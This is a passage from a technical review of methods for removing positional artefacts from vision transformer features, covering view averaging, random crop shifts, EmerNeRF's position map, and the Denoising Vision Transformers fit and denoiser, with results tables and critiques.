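| PH-Reg student | 84.9% | 48.7% | 0.431 |

Yang and colleagues' denoiser did somewhat better on both segmentation tests (85.4% and 48.9%) and about equally well on depth (0.433). Chen and colleagues think DINOv2's artefacts are static enough to favour a method that models a fixed pattern.

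The gains for CLIP look much larger, partly because the teacher also used a modified attention layer. Chen and colleagues measured how well patch features match the names of objects, averaged over eight segmentation benchmarks. The student scored 41.9%, compared with 32.2% for the plain CLIP features it is based on. Its teacher used NACLIP, which changes CLIP's last attention layer to favour nearby patches and scores 39.4% without view averaging. The student's 2.4-point improvement over NACLIP is a fairer measure of view averaging, though it also includes the effect of the registers and the extra training.

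When Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with ALiBi, they tried using features averaged over transformed images as the training target. These averages took a lot of computation to produce and gave no better results than the original features, possibly because ALiBi already made it hard for the new model to reproduce the positional bias.

### Random shifts in the training loss

A student model can learn to output features averaged over shifted views without anyone computing the average. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, trained one vision model to imitate three teachers: DINOv3, SigLIP2 and the segmentation model SAM3. In their earlier models, student and teacher received the same crop, so the student also learned each teacher's fixed patterns. C-RADIOv4 shifts the crop randomly and independently for the student and each teacher, in steps of whole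 patches. The loss is the squared difference between student and teacher features over the area their crops share.

Consider content at position $q$ in the student's crop and $q+d$ in the teacher's, where the offset $d$ is random. The teacher's feature is $\mu + f + g^{q+d}$. The student has no way to know $d$, and under squared error its best prediction is the mean:

$$\mu + f + \mathbb{E}_d\big[g^{q+d}\big]$$

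This is the same kind of average that PH-Reg computes, but each training step needs only one run per teacher. A second loss applies the idea to the student by training it to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a differently shifted crop.

Ranzinger and colleagues write that the shifts prevent the student from determining the exact positions of the patches it is matching. But approximate position is enough to reproduce a smooth gradient. The student has access to $q$, and if the offsets are small compared with the image, it can still learn the blurred position term.

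The larger C-RADIOv4 model scored 55.2% mIoU on ADE20K, up from its predecessor's 52.8%, and 60.6 on SPair keypoint matching, up from 58.5. Its scores for depth and surface orientation fell by less than a point. The model still needs only one run per image. But Ranzinger and colleagues also changed the teachers, the range of training resolutions and other parts of the loss, so the random shifts may account for only a fraction of the gain.

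The same group had encountered these patterns a year earlier while trying to raise the resolution of features from models such as CLIP, which accept only small images (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, *FeatSharp*, 2025). Their method builds on *FeatUp* (2024), which trains an upsampler to agree with the features of slightly transformed copies of the image. Patterns fixed to the grid conflict with this requirement, so FeatSharp adds a learned step that removes positional artefacts before upsampling. According to *AnyUp* (2025), this step must be trained separately for each model.

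Sharpening alone does not remove positional bias. *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025) presents a convolutional upsampler for micrographs, but its output still has a clear top-to-bottom gradient, which led to a poor segmentation.

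## Fitting a content field to each image

Averaging over views weakens the position term without estimating it, so a smooth gradient remains unless the views happen to cancel it. The same views contain enough information to estimate position and content together. One set of unknown vectors describes the content, another describes the grid positions, and an optimiser adjusts both until their sums match the model's features. The content vectors come from a neural field, a small network that takes a coordinate and returns a feature vector.

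### One position map for a whole drive

*EmerNeRF*, from late 2023, used this idea on recordings from self-driving cars. It reconstructs a street in three dimensions with a neural field that gives every point in space a density, a colour and a feature vector. To predict the colour or DINOv2 feature at a pixel, it samples points along the line of sight and takes a weighted sum of their colours or feature vectors, with most weight on the first dense surface.

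The position term does not fit into such a field. A road sign stays in one place in the street but crosses the picture as the car drives past, while the position pattern stays fixed to the picture. *EmerNeRF* therefore adds a learned map $U$ that depends only on the pixel $(u,v)$:

$$\hat y(u,v) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k f_k + \Big(1-\sum_k w_k\Big) f_{\text{sky}}}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{A\,U(u,v) + b}_{\text{position}}$$

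Here $f_k$ is the feature of the $k$-th sampled point, $w_k$ is its weight, and $f_{\text{sky}}$ is the sky's feature, which depends on the viewing direction. The map has 80 rows and 120 columns, with 32 numbers in each cell, or about 307,000 in all. *EmerNeRF* interpolates between the cells nearest to the pixel, and a linear layer ($A$ and $b$) turns the resulting 32 numbers into a feature vector. All frames from the car's three front cameras share this map.

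The map can be this small because *EmerNeRF* first compresses the features from 768 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis. It runs DINOv2 on 644 × 966 pixel images with overlapping patches 7 pixels apart, which gives a 91 × 137 grid. The map is slightly coarser than that grid, so it would blur a pattern that alternates from one patch to the next.

To measure the benefit, *EmerNeRF* labels points in the reconstructed street as road, building, vehicle and so on. The researchers annotated every tenth frame, averaged the features of each class, and gave every occupied point in the other frames the class with the nearest average. The table shows accuracy over 120 recordings in three groups, with the groups weighted equally:

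| Features | Position map | Accuracy over all points | Accuracy averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | no | 44.60% | 52.76% |
| DINO | yes | 55.74% | 56.67% |
| DINOv2 | no | 45.13% | 53.90% |
| DINOv2 | yes | 62.05% | 59.74% |

The increase from 45.13% to 62.05% is the 37.5% relative gain in the *EmerNeRF* abstract. The results text of the conference version gives an average gain of 78%, which contradicts the paper's table and abstract. Averaged over classes, the relative gain is only 10.8%, so the map mainly helps with the classes that make up most of the street.

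The original DINO improved by a quarter in relative terms, although its feature maps look almost free of artefacts. This improvement agrees with Pawlowsky and colleagues' finding that a probe can recover position from DINO. In the recordings without moving objects, DINOv2 did worse than DINO before the correction (38.7% against 43.1%) and better after it (63.2% against 55.0%).

The separation depends on the car's movement. When the car drives straight ahead, each pixel of a camera keeps pointing in the same direction, so the feature of the sky at that pixel never changes and the map can absorb part of that feature. In some of the benchmark's recordings the car stands still, so every fixed object stays at the same pixel, and the only remaining constraint is that three cameras with different views share one map. The published accuracies combine these recordings with others made at night, in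 rain or at high speed, so the effect of standing still is unknown.

### From a moving camera to random crops

A single photograph has no camera movement, but cropping has a similar effect. Two of the researchers behind *EmerNeRF* worked with others on *Denoising Vision Transformers*, whose first stage fits one photograph at a time. Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take 768 random crops of the photograph. Each covers between 10% and 50% of it and has an aspect ratio between 3:4 and 4:3. Flip each crop with a probability of one half.
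2. Resize every crop to the input size of the frozen model, run the model, and store the patch features.
3. Fit a content field $F$, a position map $G$ and a residual network $h$ to the stored features for 20,000 steps. Each step uses 2,048 randomly chosen features.
4. Discard $G$ and $h$. The values of $F$ across the photograph are the cleaned features.

For DINOv2, the crops yield about 1.05 million patch features, and the optimiser uses each of them about 39 times.

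The content field $F$ takes a position in the photograph, given as two numbers between 0 and 1. It consists of 16 grids laid over the photograph, from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, with eight learned numbers stored at every grid point. The field interpolates between the nearest points of each grid, joins the results into a list of 128 numbers, and passes the list through a two-layer network. This design is called a hash grid because it stores the numbers in tables of limited size, where two grid points may share an entry. The coarse grids capture what large areas have in common, and the fine ones capture detail.

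The position map $G$ has one vector for each position in the patch grid, learned directly, without a network. The grid is 37 × 37 for models with 14-pixel patches and 518 × 518-pixel images, and 32 × 32 for models with 16-pixel patches and 512 × 512-pixel images. All 768 crops of a photograph share the same $G$.

The residual network $h$ accounts for whatever $F$ and $G$ cannot. It has three layers and computes its output from the raw patch feature alone.

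### The losses and the two phases

Let $y$ be the raw feature at grid position $i$ in one crop, and let $p$ be the point of the photograph that this patch shows. The fit predicts

$$\hat y' = F(p) + G(i), \qquad \hat\Delta = h(y), \qquad \hat y = \hat y' + \mathrm{sg}(\hat\Delta)$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient. It passes a value on unchanged but prevents the optimiser from adjusting the parameters that produced it. The losses are

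$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} = 1 - \cos(y, \hat y) + \lVert y - \hat y \rVert_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{residual}} = \lVert \mathrm{sg}(y - \hat y') - \hat\Delta \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lVert \hat\Delta \rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{residual}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The distance loss makes the prediction match the raw feature. Its cosine part compares only directions, and its Euclidean part also compares lengths. The residual loss trains $h$ to predict what $F$ and $G$ leave unexplained. The sparsity loss penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries, so that $F$ and $G$ explain as much as possible.

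The stop-gradients determine which loss trains which part. Without the one in $\hat y$, the distance loss would also train $h$. Since $h$ receives the raw feature as input, it could learn to return that feature unchanged, and the prediction would be perfect even if $F$ and $G$ had learned nothing. The stop-gradient in the residual loss lets $h$ adapt to the error of $F$ and $G$ without also training $F$ and $G$ to make that error easier for $h$ to predict. Yang and colleagues also treat the raw features as constants, so training never changes the vision transformer.

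The optimisation has two phases of 10,000 steps each. In the first, Yang and colleagues train $F$ and $G$ with the distance loss alone and leave out the residual. They then freeze $G$ and train $F$ and $h$ together on the full loss. By the time $h$ starts training, $F$ and $G$ already explain a large part of the features, so little is left for $h$ to explain.

Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every model they studied. The whole process takes 100 to 160 seconds per image, including the 768 runs of the model. Processing 10,000 images one at a time would take 12 to 19 days, though many processors working in parallel can finish within hours. Yang and colleagues consider the fit too slow for real-time use, which is one reason they went on to train a denoiser.

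### Why crops separate the two terms

A small example shows how the separation works. Take a strip with four pieces of content, a, b, c and d, and a model with only two grid positions. Each feature is a single number. The content terms are 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the position terms are 0 on the left and 3 on the right. Three crops then give these features:

| | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
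| First crop | a: 1 | b: 7 |
| Second crop | b: 4 | c: 5 |
| Third crop | c: 2 | d: 8 |

The feature for content b is 7 on the right and 4 on the left, so the right position must add 3 more than the left one. If the left position adds 0, the content terms are 1, 4, 2 and 5. We can find the term for d, although d appears in only one place, because we know from b how much the right position adds.

The feature for content c also changes by 3 between the two positions, as the additive model requires. If it had changed by 1, no content and position terms could have matched all six features, which would have been evidence of an interaction or an effect of the surroundings. A real fit involves many such comparisons, and when the comparisons disagree, the fitted terms are a compromise.

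The argument works for any number of crops. Suppose that $F, G$ and $F', G'$ both match every feature exactly. Then for every point $p$ that occurs at some grid position $i$,

$$F'(p) - F(p) = G(i) - G'(i)$$

The left side depends only on the point and the right side only on the grid position. So if one point occurs at two grid positions, the right side is the same at both, and if two points occur at one grid position, the left side is the same for both. If chains of such overlaps connect all points and positions, both sides equal the same constant vector everywhere. The crops therefore determine $F$ and $G$ except for this constant, which cannot be assigned to either from any set of views.

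With 768 crops, the chains are dense. With few crops, each point occurs at only a few grid positions, and the fine grids of $F$ can store the position term as if it were content. Yang and colleagues found that using fewer views led to overfitting and that results improved with more views.

#### What a content field alone leaves behind

Fitting $F$ without $G$ amounts to averaging over the crops, which does not remove some position patterns. For example, a position term might rise steadily from 0 in the top row of the grid to 1 in the bottom row, with crops half as tall as the photograph. A point on the top edge of the photograph appears only in crops that start there, so it always lands in the top row and its average is 0. A point a quarter of the way down lands anywhere from the top row to the middle, with an average of 0.25, and a point in the middle lands anywhere, with an average of 0.5.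 The averages reproduce the original ramp across the photograph instead of the grid.

Other crop sizes change the shape of the ramp, but a point on the top edge still lands in the top row every time, and left-right flips do not help. A fit that includes $G$ removes the ramp because it can be measured from the differences between the same point's features at different heights in the grid.

The explicit map also reduces the error from the final layer normalisation. In each crop, a shared $G$, like a subtracted average, removes too little position from plain patches and too much from busy ones. But the direction of this error changes with the patch's position in the crop, so much of it cancels when $F$ fits one vector across all crops. Points near the edges of the photograph benefit less because they appear at fewer positions.

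### The content term changes with the crop

The separation relies on equivariance. Yang and colleagues start from the principle that an object's features should not change with the viewing window, size or orientation. They present this as an ideal and do not measure how closely each model meets it.

Crops of 10% to 50% make this assumption less plausible. If the percentages refer to area, as in the usual cropping function, a square crop of a square photograph has sides 32% to 71% as long as the photograph's. Resizing such a crop to full size enlarges its content by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. No crop contains the whole photograph, so the fit never includes a patch with the surroundings it has in normal use. $F$ also has no input for the size of the crop, so it must give the same vector to a patch that shows a whole eye in one crop and a patch that shows only the pupil in another.

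For example, a patch of brown fur on a bear may have a feature close to "bear" in a wide crop that includes the head, but a feature that describes a texture in a narrow crop. Since $F$ has only one vector for this point, that vector must either match one of the two features or fall between them.

The form of the loss affects that choice. Minimising squared distances, as in the view averaging of Chen and colleagues, gives the mean, so fur that counts as "bear" in 60% of crops gets a vector 60% of the way towards "bear". Yang and colleagues' formula uses the unsquared Euclidean distance, which on its own is smallest exactly at the majority feature, here "bear", so the 40% of narrow crops have no influence. This makes $F$ less sensitive to a few unusual crops, but the range of crop sizes can then determine which of two meanings ends up in $F$.

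Some effects of context end up in $G$. A patch at the edge of a crop has no neighbours on one side, whatever the crop shows. If this changes the patch's feature similarly in every crop, the change recurs at the same grid positions and looks like a position term. Removing this change may be desirable, because ordinary photographs have edges too, but position encoding does not cause it.

The method can also make the opposite error and keep an artefact in $F$ if it moves with the photograph, as content does. An example would be a high-norm token that appears on the same piece of blank wall in most crops. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) groups this method with others that remove only a component named in advance, such as position.

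### A new position map for every photograph

Yang and colleagues fit a new position term, $G$, from scratch for each photograph, so the fit makes $G$ constant only across views of the same photograph. They call $G$ input-independent, but their project page, *DVT*, describes it more precisely as the artefacts shared across all views.

The position term can therefore differ between photographs. Sky at the top of a photograph causes no bias, because the crops move the sky to many heights in the grid.

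However, $G$ is fitted to the crops of one photograph, so other photographs cannot correct its errors. Each fit also has its own unassignable constant. A shared map, like the one *EmerNeRF* uses for a drive, would leave a single constant for all photographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues observe that positional bias often takes the form of simple ramps in the same channels across images, which suggests that sharing would be feasible.

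Fitting each photograph separately allows a direct test of input invariance. One could subtract the mean from each fitted map $G$ and measure how much of the remaining variation is common to all photographs. Yang and colleagues instead compared the maps by eye with DINOv2's output for a blank input. If the maps agree across photographs, their average would estimate the position term without the sky content that contaminates an average of raw features.

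### What the residual can absorb

In the additive model, the residual represents the interaction between position and content, but the network $h$ is not restricted to that interaction. Its input is the raw feature, which includes the position and content terms, and it can reproduce parts of either. It receives no coordinates, so it can only get information about position from the raw feature.

Suppose $h$ returned a tenth of each content term. $F$ would need to supply only the other nine tenths for the sum to match the raw feature. Since the method keeps $F$ and discards the residual, that tenth of the content would be lost. If $h$ returned a larger share of some kinds of content than of others, the directions of the cleaned features would also change.

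The residual is less likely to absorb the position term in the second phase. $G$ is fixed and already supplies that term, so a copy in the residual would count position twice, and the residual loss would push $h$ to remove it. If the first phase left $G$ too small, though, $h$ could supply the missing part, which would help keep it out of $F$.

Two features of the design limit this problem. The sparsity loss penalises every entry of the residual, and the hidden layers of $h$ are only a quarter as wide as the feature vector (192 units for a base-size model). Yang and colleagues saw no pronounced patterns in the residuals of DINO and MAE, the two models with the weakest artefacts. The position maps of both models showed smooth, slowly varying patterns.

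### The contribution of each part

In a 2024 ablation, Yang and colleagues added the parts one at a time. For each training photograph in Pascal VOC 2012, they averaged the DINOv2 features inside each annotated object and stored the averages. They then classified each pixel of a new photograph by its 20 nearest stored vectors.

| Fit | mIoU | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw DINOv2 features) | 65.35% | |
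| $F$ alone | 67.81% | +2.46 |
| $F$ and $G$ | 70.82% | +3.01 |
| $F$, $G$ and the residual | 70.94% | +0.12 |

The content field alone accounts for 44% of the total gain. Combining many views seems to improve features in ways that have little to do with position, as with the half-patch shifts that Ercan tested. The enlarged crops also give $F$ finer detail than the model extracts from the whole photograph in one run.

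Adding $G$ brings the largest improvement, and because the fits with and without $G$ use the same crops, this is the best evidence that an explicit position term is useful. The fit with $G$ is also at a disadvantage, because this test matches features between photographs and only that fit has a free constant that can differ from one photograph to the next. If the constants do differ, aligning them might raise the score further.

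The residual makes a difference of only 0.12 points, which could be chance without repeated runs. Position and content in DINOv2 may interact little at the output, $h$ may be unable to capture their interaction, or this test may be insensitive to it. The result still suggests that the residual takes little useful content away from $F$.

These experiments predate DINOv3 and SigLIP2. Ranzinger and colleagues have since described fixed patterns in newer models, including "holes" along the border of SigLIP2's feature maps and strong artefacts in SAM at the borders of the windows it divides an image into. A map like $G$ should be able to represent both, because they recur at known places in the grid. They also found fairly frequent patches of very large magnitude in a large version of DINOv3. $G$ could represent these only if they appeared at the same positions in every crop.

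### How strongly each part depends on position

To test whether the fit moves position from $F$ to $G$, Yang and colleagues used the maximal information coefficient (MIC). This measures how much one number reveals about another, including through curved relationships that a linear probe would miss. It sorts both numbers into bins and computes their mutual information, $I$, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one number from knowing the bin of the other. It then takes the best result over many ways of drawing the bins:

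$$\mathrm{MIC}(X;Y) = \max_{|X||Y| < B} \frac{I(X;Y)}{\log_2 \min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

Here $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of bins, and $B$ is the limit on their product, about 76 for a 37 × 37 grid. The division keeps the result between 0, for unrelated numbers, and 1, for numbers with an exact relationship that the bins can resolve.

A patch feature has hundreds of channels, so Yang and colleagues computed the MIC of every channel with the patch's horizontal coordinate and kept the highest value. They did the same for the vertical coordinate and averaged the two. The results come from 100 ImageNet photographs:

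| Part | DINOv2 | DeiT-III | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| $F$ | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| $G$ | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In all three models, $F$ depends less on position than the raw features do. This dependence falls most for DeiT-III, from 0.34 to 0.06, and by half for DINOv2. It is already low in CLIP's raw features, consistent with the weak positional signal that Pawlowsky and colleagues later measured in that model.

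Yang and colleagues write in their appendix that $G$ has the highest correlation with position, followed by the raw features. This is true of DINOv2 and CLIP but not of DeiT-III, where the raw features score 0.34 and $G$ scores 0.32. The difference is small, and they don't report how much the scores vary across photographs. In the main text they claim only that the raw features and $G$ both score higher than $F$, which is true of all three models.

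$G$ depends only on grid position, so a complete measure of dependence on position would give it the maximum score in every model. It scores only 0.14 in CLIP because the MIC considers one channel and one coordinate at a time. In a chequerboard pattern, for example, the row and column together determine the value, but the column alone gives no information about it. The fine-grained patterns in the deep layers of DINOv2 may therefore score lower than smooth gradients.

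The same limit applies to $F$. A low score means that no single channel follows the rows or columns closely, but many channels could still each hold a little information about position that a probe could combine. $F$ can also be too high, because the highest value among 768 channels will be above zero by chance even if the features have nothing to do with position. Repeating the calculation with shuffled coordinates would show how much of the 0.22 that remains in DINOv2 comes from this effect.

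## Training a denoiser that works on new images

Fitting a content field takes about two minutes per photograph, and each field works only for the photograph it was fitted to. In the second stage of their method, Yang and colleagues therefore train a small network, the denoiser, to predict the fitted content features directly from the raw ones. Processing a new image then takes only one run of the vision transformer and one of the denoiser.

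### One extra transformer block

The training has four steps:

1. Clean 10,000 photographs with the per-image fit. They come at random from Pascal VOC 2007 and 2012, without the validation images.
2. Pair the raw features $y$ of each photograph with the values of its content field $F$ at the same patches.
3. Add a new learned position embedding to each raw feature and pass all the features through one new transformer block.
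4. Train the embeddings and the block, together called $D$, to output $F$.

The loss is the distance loss of the first stage, with the content field as the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(D(y), F\big) + \lVert D(y) - F \rVert_2$$

This stage uses no position map or residual network because the denoiser only has to output content. The vision transformer stays frozen, and training needs no labels. Users can turn off the denoiser to get the original features.

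A base-size model has twelve blocks, so one more adds about 8% to its parameters. Yang and colleagues train on the 10,000 pairs for ten epochs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 steps. This takes around two hours on eight GPUs, or about 16 GPU-hours.

### The cost of the targets

Producing the targets takes 17 to 28 times as long as training the denoiser, if the devices are similar. At 100 to 160 seconds per photograph, 10,000 photographs need about 280 to 440 device-hours.

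Users do this computation once per model, and every later image needs only the extra block. Fitting each image separately would take less computation than building a denoiser from 10,000 targets if the collection had fewer than about 10,500 images.

A smaller training set may be enough, since Yang and colleagues report promising results with 100 to 1,000 targets. A hundred targets would take 3 to 4 device-hours, and a thousand would take 28 to 44.

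### Separately cleaned images drift apart

Besides saving time, the second stage is meant to make features easier to compare across images. Cleaning photographs one at a time leaves a shift between their features, which Yang and colleagues expect a denoiser trained on many photographs to reduce. They do not report the size of this shift before or after the second stage.

One possible cause, which Yang and colleagues don't name, is the free constant in each fit. A denoiser would average it out. Suppose that two photographs contain a patch with the same raw feature and a true content value of 5. One fit moves a constant of 1 from the position map into the content field, and the other moves it the opposite way, so the two targets are 6 and 4. If the surroundings are also alike, the denoiser receives the same input both times and must give the same output, and the output that minimizes squared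 error is 5, the average of the two targets.

In general, if the target for photograph $k$ is $f + c_k$ and the constant $c_k$ has nothing to do with the content, the best prediction under squared error is

$$f + \mathbb{E}[c_k]$$

The denoiser then adds the same constant to every photograph. The actual loss uses cosine similarity and an unsquared distance, so the constant isn't necessarily the mean, but the argument is otherwise the same.

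The argument fails if the constants depend on what the photographs show. For example, if fits to snow scenes tended to have a larger constant, the denoiser could learn to add a larger constant to their features. Comparing the mean feature of each photograph before and after the denoiser would show how much of the shift remains.

### Whether the denoiser needs coordinates

Yang and colleagues compared four designs on DINOv2, using a linear probe on Pascal VOC 2012:

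| Denoiser | mIoU | Change from raw features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.60% | |
| Three layers of 1 × 1 convolutions | 82.15% | −1.45 |
| Three layers of 3 × 3 convolutions | 83.27% | −0.33 |
| Transformer block without position embeddings | 84.81% | +1.21 |
| Transformer block with position embeddings | 84.84% | +1.24 |

A 1 × 1 convolution processes each patch separately, while three layers of 3 × 3 convolutions combine information from a 7 × 7 area of patches. Both networks made the features worse. A transformer block adds its update to the feature it receives, so it can leave most of that feature unchanged. The convolutional networks, as Yang and colleagues describe them, have no such shortcut and must rebuild every feature from scratch, which could lose detail. Because of this difference, the results do not prove that a denoiser needs attention across the whole grid.

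Removing the position embeddings lowers performance by only 0.03 points. Without them, the block receives no patch coordinates, and shuffling its input patches shuffles its output in the same way. It must therefore rely on the features themselves to correct for position.

This is plausible for DINOv2, since linear probes recover position from its features quite well. If position lies along directions that content rarely uses, the block can shrink the features along those directions, much as projection does, without being given the location of any patch. Attention can also reduce the position signal. When it mixes features from patches of sky in different parts of the grid, their position terms partly cancel, as they do when averaging over shifted views.

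Much of the improvement may also come from something other than removing position, and the denoiser would not need coordinates for that part. Repeating the comparison on CLIP, where linear probes find little positional information, would help test this. If the denoiser does correct for position, the embeddings should matter more there.

Yang and colleagues kept the embeddings because the resulting feature maps looked better in fine details. If the embedding at position $i$ equals $-g^i$, adding it cancels the position term before the block processes the features.

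### Results in 2024

The main tests compare each base-size model with and without its denoiser. A linear layer predicts segmentation and depth from the frozen features. The depth score is the share of pixels whose predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

| Model | Pascal VOC 2012, mIoU | ADE20K, mIoU | NYUv2, depth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.00 → 66.22 | 31.03 → 32.40 | 73.19 → 73.53 |
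| DeiT-III | 70.62 → 73.36 | 32.73 → 36.57 | 72.16 → 71.36 |
| EVA-02 | 71.52 → 73.15 | 37.45 → 37.87 | 63.68 → 68.52 |
| CLIP | 77.78 → 79.01 | 40.51 → 41.10 | 73.95 → 74.61 |
| DINOv2 | 83.60 → 84.84 | 47.29 → 48.66 | 86.88 → 87.58 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 83.64 → 84.50 | 48.22 → 49.34 | 87.88 → 88.26 |

All values are percentages. Segmentation improves in all twelve comparisons, by 0.42 to 3.84 points. The ADE20K results are the stricter test because the denoisers were trained on photographs from Pascal VOC, not ADE20K. DINOv2 gains about as much with registers as without them, so denoising and registers complement each other.

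Depth results are less uniform. Four of the six models improve on both the depth score and relative error. DeiT-III gets slightly worse on both, with relative error rising from 0.1788 to 0.1802. DINO's depth score improves a little, but its relative error rises from 0.1701 to 0.1731.

Object detection improves by 0.5 to 1.2 points after Yang and colleagues add fixed position embeddings back to the cleaned features. Image classification from patch features improves by at most 0.6 points.

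The largest change is in object discovery, where a method called LOST tries to locate an object without labels. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a labelled object exceeds 0.5. DINOv2's accuracy rises from 30.8% to 58.0% on Pascal VOC 2007 and from 23.4% to 46.7% on COCO. With registers, its accuracy rises from 38.0% to 56.1% on Pascal VOC 2007.

These gains depend on how LOST decides which patches belong to an object. Yang and colleagues used the length of the feature vectors, which they chose after seeing that cleaned features were longer on objects. That choice may suit cleaned features better than raw ones. They also quote a score of 55.4%, reported by Darcet and colleagues, for a larger DINOv2 with registers. That model differs in size and training data, but its score suggests that raw features can score much higher than 30.8%.

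The training did not aim to change the length of the feature vectors, and the change may have little to do with position. A background patch can mean different things in different crops, so its features may point in different directions. A single vector fitted to all of them tends to be shorter than any of them. An object that keeps its meaning across crops would keep a longer vector, and the denoiser would learn this difference in length from its targets.

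### What an extra trained block could contribute

The denoiser removes position and adds a trained block at the same time, so a higher score could come from either or both. Yang and colleagues argue that the added parameters matter little, because their denoised base model matches or beats the giant DINOv2 model, which is 13 times its size. On Pascal VOC, the denoised base model scores 84.84%, compared with a published 83.0% for the giant model. But their raw base model already scores 83.60%, so this gap partly reflects a difference in test set-up. On ADE20K, the giant model scores slightly higher than the denoised base model, at 49.0% compared with 48.66%.

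Parameter counts also don't reflect much of what the extra block learns, because its targets contain the finer detail of the enlarged crops. *Another BRIXEL in the Wall* (2025) shows how much finer features can help. It trains an add-on to reproduce a model's high-resolution feature maps, without aiming to remove position. The add-on raises ADE20K scores from 46.7% to 49.2% for DINOv3 and from 36.6% to 40.8% for SigLIP 2. Those gains are as large as most of the denoiser's, although the test set-ups differ.

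The pattern of the denoiser's gains is also ambiguous. The original DINO has few visible artefacts, yet it gains 1.37 points on ADE20K, the same as DINOv2. This could be because the extra block improves features in general, or because DINO's smooth position gradients do harm that is hard to see in a coloured map.

Linear-probe results give another reason for doubt. Projecting out position directions left Franca's linear-probe scores unchanged, while the denoiser raised DINOv2's by more than a point, which suggests that the denoiser does something a linear projection cannot. It might correct for the varying size of the position term or pass useful information between patches.

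As a control, Yang and colleagues trained a denoiser on targets from a content field fitted without a position map, so nothing in the fit modeled position explicitly. The denoiser had the same architecture as the one in the full method and learned from the same kind of crops. It scored higher than the raw features and lower than the full method, so part of the full method's gain comes from combining views and training an extra block, and part from the position map. They show this result only as a plot, so the exact shares are hard to state.

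A sharper control would keep everything except the removal of position. One could fit $F$ and $G$ as usual and then train the same block on the target

$$F + G - \bar G$$

where $\bar G$ is the mean of $G$ over the grid. This target has the same detail and the same free constant as $F$, but the position pattern is back in place. If a denoiser trained on it did as well as the original one, removing position would have contributed nothing to the score. A second control would add an untrained block to the raw model and train it on the segmentation labels together with the linear layer, to measure what extra capacity alone can do.

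### Weaker results on CLIP models

An extra trained block does not guarantee an improvement. Chen and colleagues tested denoisers on several CLIP models as a baseline for their own method. Their linear probes gave these mIoU scores before and after denoising, in per cent:

| Model | Pascal VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 73.88 → 74.74 | 35.78 → 36.39 |
| OpenCLIP | 71.31 → 71.03 | 37.68 → 36.69 |
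| DFN-CLIP | 71.98 → 70.47 | 36.81 → 35.77 |

OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP were trained on different image collections from OpenAI's model, and the denoiser makes both worse. Chen and colleagues think that CLIP's artefacts, unlike DINOv2's, do not stay at fixed positions in the grid. If so, the position map cannot capture them, and the denoiser is trained on poor targets. Their method, PH-Reg, has no position map and improved both models on both datasets.

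These results do not directly contradict the gain that Yang and colleagues report for CLIP. Their CLIP model appears, from its identifier, to have been trained further as an ImageNet classifier. Its raw features score higher than those of any of the three models in the table, and its artefacts may also differ.

The denoiser can do more harm when there is no trained probe. Chen and colleagues also tested it on the eight benchmarks that compare patch features with text vectors for object names. For MaskCLIP, which takes its patch features from the values in CLIP's last attention layer, denoising lowered the average score from 32.2% to 31.0% and the score for objects in COCO from 26.9% to 20.9%. With a linear probe on Pascal VOC, denoising had raised the score for the same features from 70.3% to 71.4%.

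The free constant might explain this difference. If the denoiser adds a constant vector to every patch, a linear probe can absorb it in its bias, but the similarities between patches and text vectors change because the text vectors don't shift with the patches. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit every case. For example, denoising raised the average for NACLIP from 39.4% to 39.9%.

### Images, resolutions and layers beyond the training data

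Random errors in the fits used as targets matter little, because 10,000 photographs with 1,369 patches each provide almost 14 million training pairs. But the denoiser learns to reproduce errors that recur in many photographs, such as those from features whose meaning changed in tight crops and from high-norm tokens that the fit kept as content.

New images also need to resemble the training photographs. Denoisers trained on Pascal VOC work on other everyday scenes (ADE20K) and on rooms (NYUv2). Yang and colleagues did not test micrographs or satellite images, where nothing in the training restricts what the network does. Projection is more predictable on such images because it applies the same linear map to any input.

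Resolution is another limitation. Yang and colleagues trained and tested their segmentation and detection models on images of 518 × 518 pixels. A larger image has more patches, so users must interpolate the position embeddings of both the denoiser and the vision transformer. Leaving out the denoiser's embeddings removes the need to interpolate them, but the position term in the raw features may still change.

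Each denoiser works on only one layer. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the last layer and note that users who need clean features from several layers might have to train a denoiser for each. The pattern differs between layers, so each denoiser would need its own targets. One run of the vision transformer yields the raw features of every layer, but the fits have to be repeated for each layer, so four layers could take up to four times the 280 to 440 device-hours.

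### Denoisers for newer models

It is unclear whether anyone has trained this kind of denoiser on DINOv3. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, which compares several ways to clean features, lists the denoiser as available only for DINOv2. In 2024, Yang and colleagues suggested studying rotary encoding to reduce artefacts at the source. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding and still has a strong positional bias, which counts against that idea.

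The method itself should transfer, since it needs only a frozen model's outputs. Projection needs no training, which may be one reason why Cuttano and colleagues and *DINO-KNN* use it instead to clean DINOv3's features.

For SigLIP 2, the closest counterpart is the cleaning step in FeatSharp, which adds a learned map $g$ to the output $f(x)$ of the frozen model:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + g$$

The map is the same for all images, so it can cancel a fixed position term but not interactions between position and content. Subtracting an average map has the same limit. However, training chooses $g$ to make different views of an image agree, so a tendency for sky to be at the top should distort it less than it distorts an average. A transformer block with local attention then combines an enlarged version of the features with features from separate tiles of the image. Training compares views directly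 and needs no fitted target for each photograph.

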